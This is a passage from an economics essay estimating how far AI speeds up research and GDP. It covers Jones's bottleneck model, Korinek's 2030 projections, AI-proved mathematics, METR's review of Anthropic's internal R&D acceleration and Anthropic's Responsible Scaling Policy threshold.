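| 25% | 2.5 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 4.3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 75% | 11 times | 36 times | 216 times |
| 90% | 37 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI has to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks before it can be transformative, however intelligent it is. Once it does 80% of those tasks, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. An elasticity of 0.5 is typical of the hundreds of fields that Jones examined in an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. That study compared teams of people, so the value for AI could differ.

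Even the top row is optimistic, because "machines" include microscopes, particle accelerators and the buildings that house them. If AI could do only half of what research equipment and materials do now, unlimited intelligence at those tasks would speed up research by a factor of 1.44 instead of 2.25.

Jones points out that his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, hugely improved one important task but hasn't sped up drug design much overall. Jones expects AI to make far more difference in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of it.

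Testing, approval and adoption add further delays. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve, instant design would bring it to patients only 20% sooner. But Agrawal and colleagues think the bottleneck argument might miss ways AI could change how scientists work, for instance by turning their hunches into testable hypotheses. A model with a fixed list of tasks doesn't allow for such changes.

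Jones also describes a lower standard, "economically meaningful AI", which speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.2 or 1.5. This standard seems a reasonable candidate for "significant". If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards would rise about 47-fold over 150 years instead of 15-fold.

### Why faster research takes so long to affect GDP

Jones estimates that research makes up about 3% of the economy. If that holds worldwide, research will cost roughly $3.8 trillion in 2026. Even if AI did all of it for free, the direct saving would be below Davidson's $5 trillion threshold. The larger gains come from using what researchers discover, which takes longer.

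Korinek and colleagues estimate how much of this could happen by 2030. In all three of their scenarios for the US economy, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, and total factor productivity (TFP) by even less.

The effect is small partly because research in their model receives a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5% higher, so is the research budget, and TFP growth rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. In the extreme scenario, the research budget is about a third larger by 2030. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the gain takes decades to build up and reaches only 0.6% by 2030. In a $33 trillion economy, that 0.6% would be worth roughly $0.2 trillion a year, compared with a total gain from AI of $10.6 trillion.

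Korinek and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, mainly because the model leaves out feedback between research and automation. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but never automate anything, so research doesn't lead to better AI that could then do more research. Any such self-improvement has to be built into the assumptions about how capable AI will be. The model therefore can't produce the explosive growth seen in some other models, so its results aren't evidence against such growth.

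### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a nearly pure test of Jones's argument because it needs almost no experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s and an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved with AI that month.

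This is a significant change by almost any standard mathematicians would use, but its effect on GDP is close to zero. Statisticians value most university research, like defence, at what it costs, so mathematicians who prove more theorems for the same salary add nothing to measured output.

The results may also have little immediate use. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One problem it covers is whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, and the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Refuting that assumption matters a great deal to theorists, but for a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent by itself saves less than 2%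 of the steps.

Some of this mathematics may become valuable later. People studied prime numbers for centuries before cryptographers found a major commercial use for them in the 1970s.

Mathematics also shows the limits of counting results. In a blog post of 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI-assisted quantum computing paper that would have been a top result of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten within days of its appearance. If major results become routine, a threshold of ten a year will soon stop meaning what it did when it was set.

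Davidson's value add would also be hard to estimate here, because nobody knows how many mathematicians it would have taken to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, or how long they would have needed.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

AI research is a more important test than mathematics, because better AI could speed up work in every other field. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported its findings on 5 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. METR estimates that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

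The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was 1.7 times. Mowshowitz notes that people who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

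METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied progress by about 1.7. If progress rose with the square root of the number of researchers, as in the earlier example, the value add would be about 2.8 times. That is above Davidson's starting point of 2 and far below his end point of 10. The true value add would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping researchers in the earlier period.

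The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave a much larger figure. In informal polls, they said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gives these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

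Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

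### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company intends to manage the risks from its models, uses a threshold of this kind for AI that causes "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The policy's 2025 version defined this as an observed or projected year in which effective training compute grew by as much as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was a rise of roughly 1,000-fold within one year (35 × 35 = 1,225).

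After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Five days after the report came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on its observations of current models. Under the policy, an expected acceleration counts as much as one that has already happened.

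A comparable economic threshold would be "AI is adding $5 trillion a year, or we expect that it soon will". Including expectations makes sense when the purpose is to prepare for a danger, since waiting for proof could leave no time to prepare. It also makes the threshold depend more on judgement, and here the company is judging its own models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

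Anthropic's threshold has one clear advantage over Davidson's: it compares progress with a recorded pace rather than an estimate of the pace without AI. But effective compute and internal benchmark scores are much less accessible than GDP, and a threshold for one company can't measure progress in medicine or energy.

Crossing the threshold also does not stop anything automatically. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the policy's third version as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. He thinks its most important parts are regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, and points at which senior executives, the board or the trust that helps oversee the company can veto a large advance in capabilities.

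### Progress that never reaches production

Someone who defines "transformative" by how people live could object that none of this counts yet, because a proof or a better benchmark score changes little until somebody builds something with it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that steam engines, electricity, modern medicine and computers never pushed the trend growth of income per person in the world's leading economy above 3% a year. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that standard models predict faster growth from more researchers, but countries have added many researchers without seeing the predicted growth.

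The history of past inventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of those inventions could do research by itself. The point about researchers is harder to answer, because it suggests that ideas get harder to find. Faster research would then raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, unless research kept speeding up. On the estimate Korinek and colleagues use, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 27%, after which growth would return to its old rate. AI could avoid this if each improvement helped produce the next, a feedback their model leaves out.

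The objection is convincing for "transformative" but less so for "significant". Someone estimating how much time is left to prepare for more capable AI needs to know that AI research has sped up, even if GDP hasn't changed. AI research also reaches customers sooner than most research, since a developer can sell a better model within months, though customers may be slow to make full use of it.

For technology as a whole, how many fields accelerate probably matters more than how fast the fastest one improves. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Suppose output depends equally on two technologies, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and AI makes one improve by 20% a year while the other improves by 1%. Output grows by about 6.5% a year for the first decade, but by only 1.8% a year over the next two decades,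 even though the faster technology keeps improving by 20% a year.
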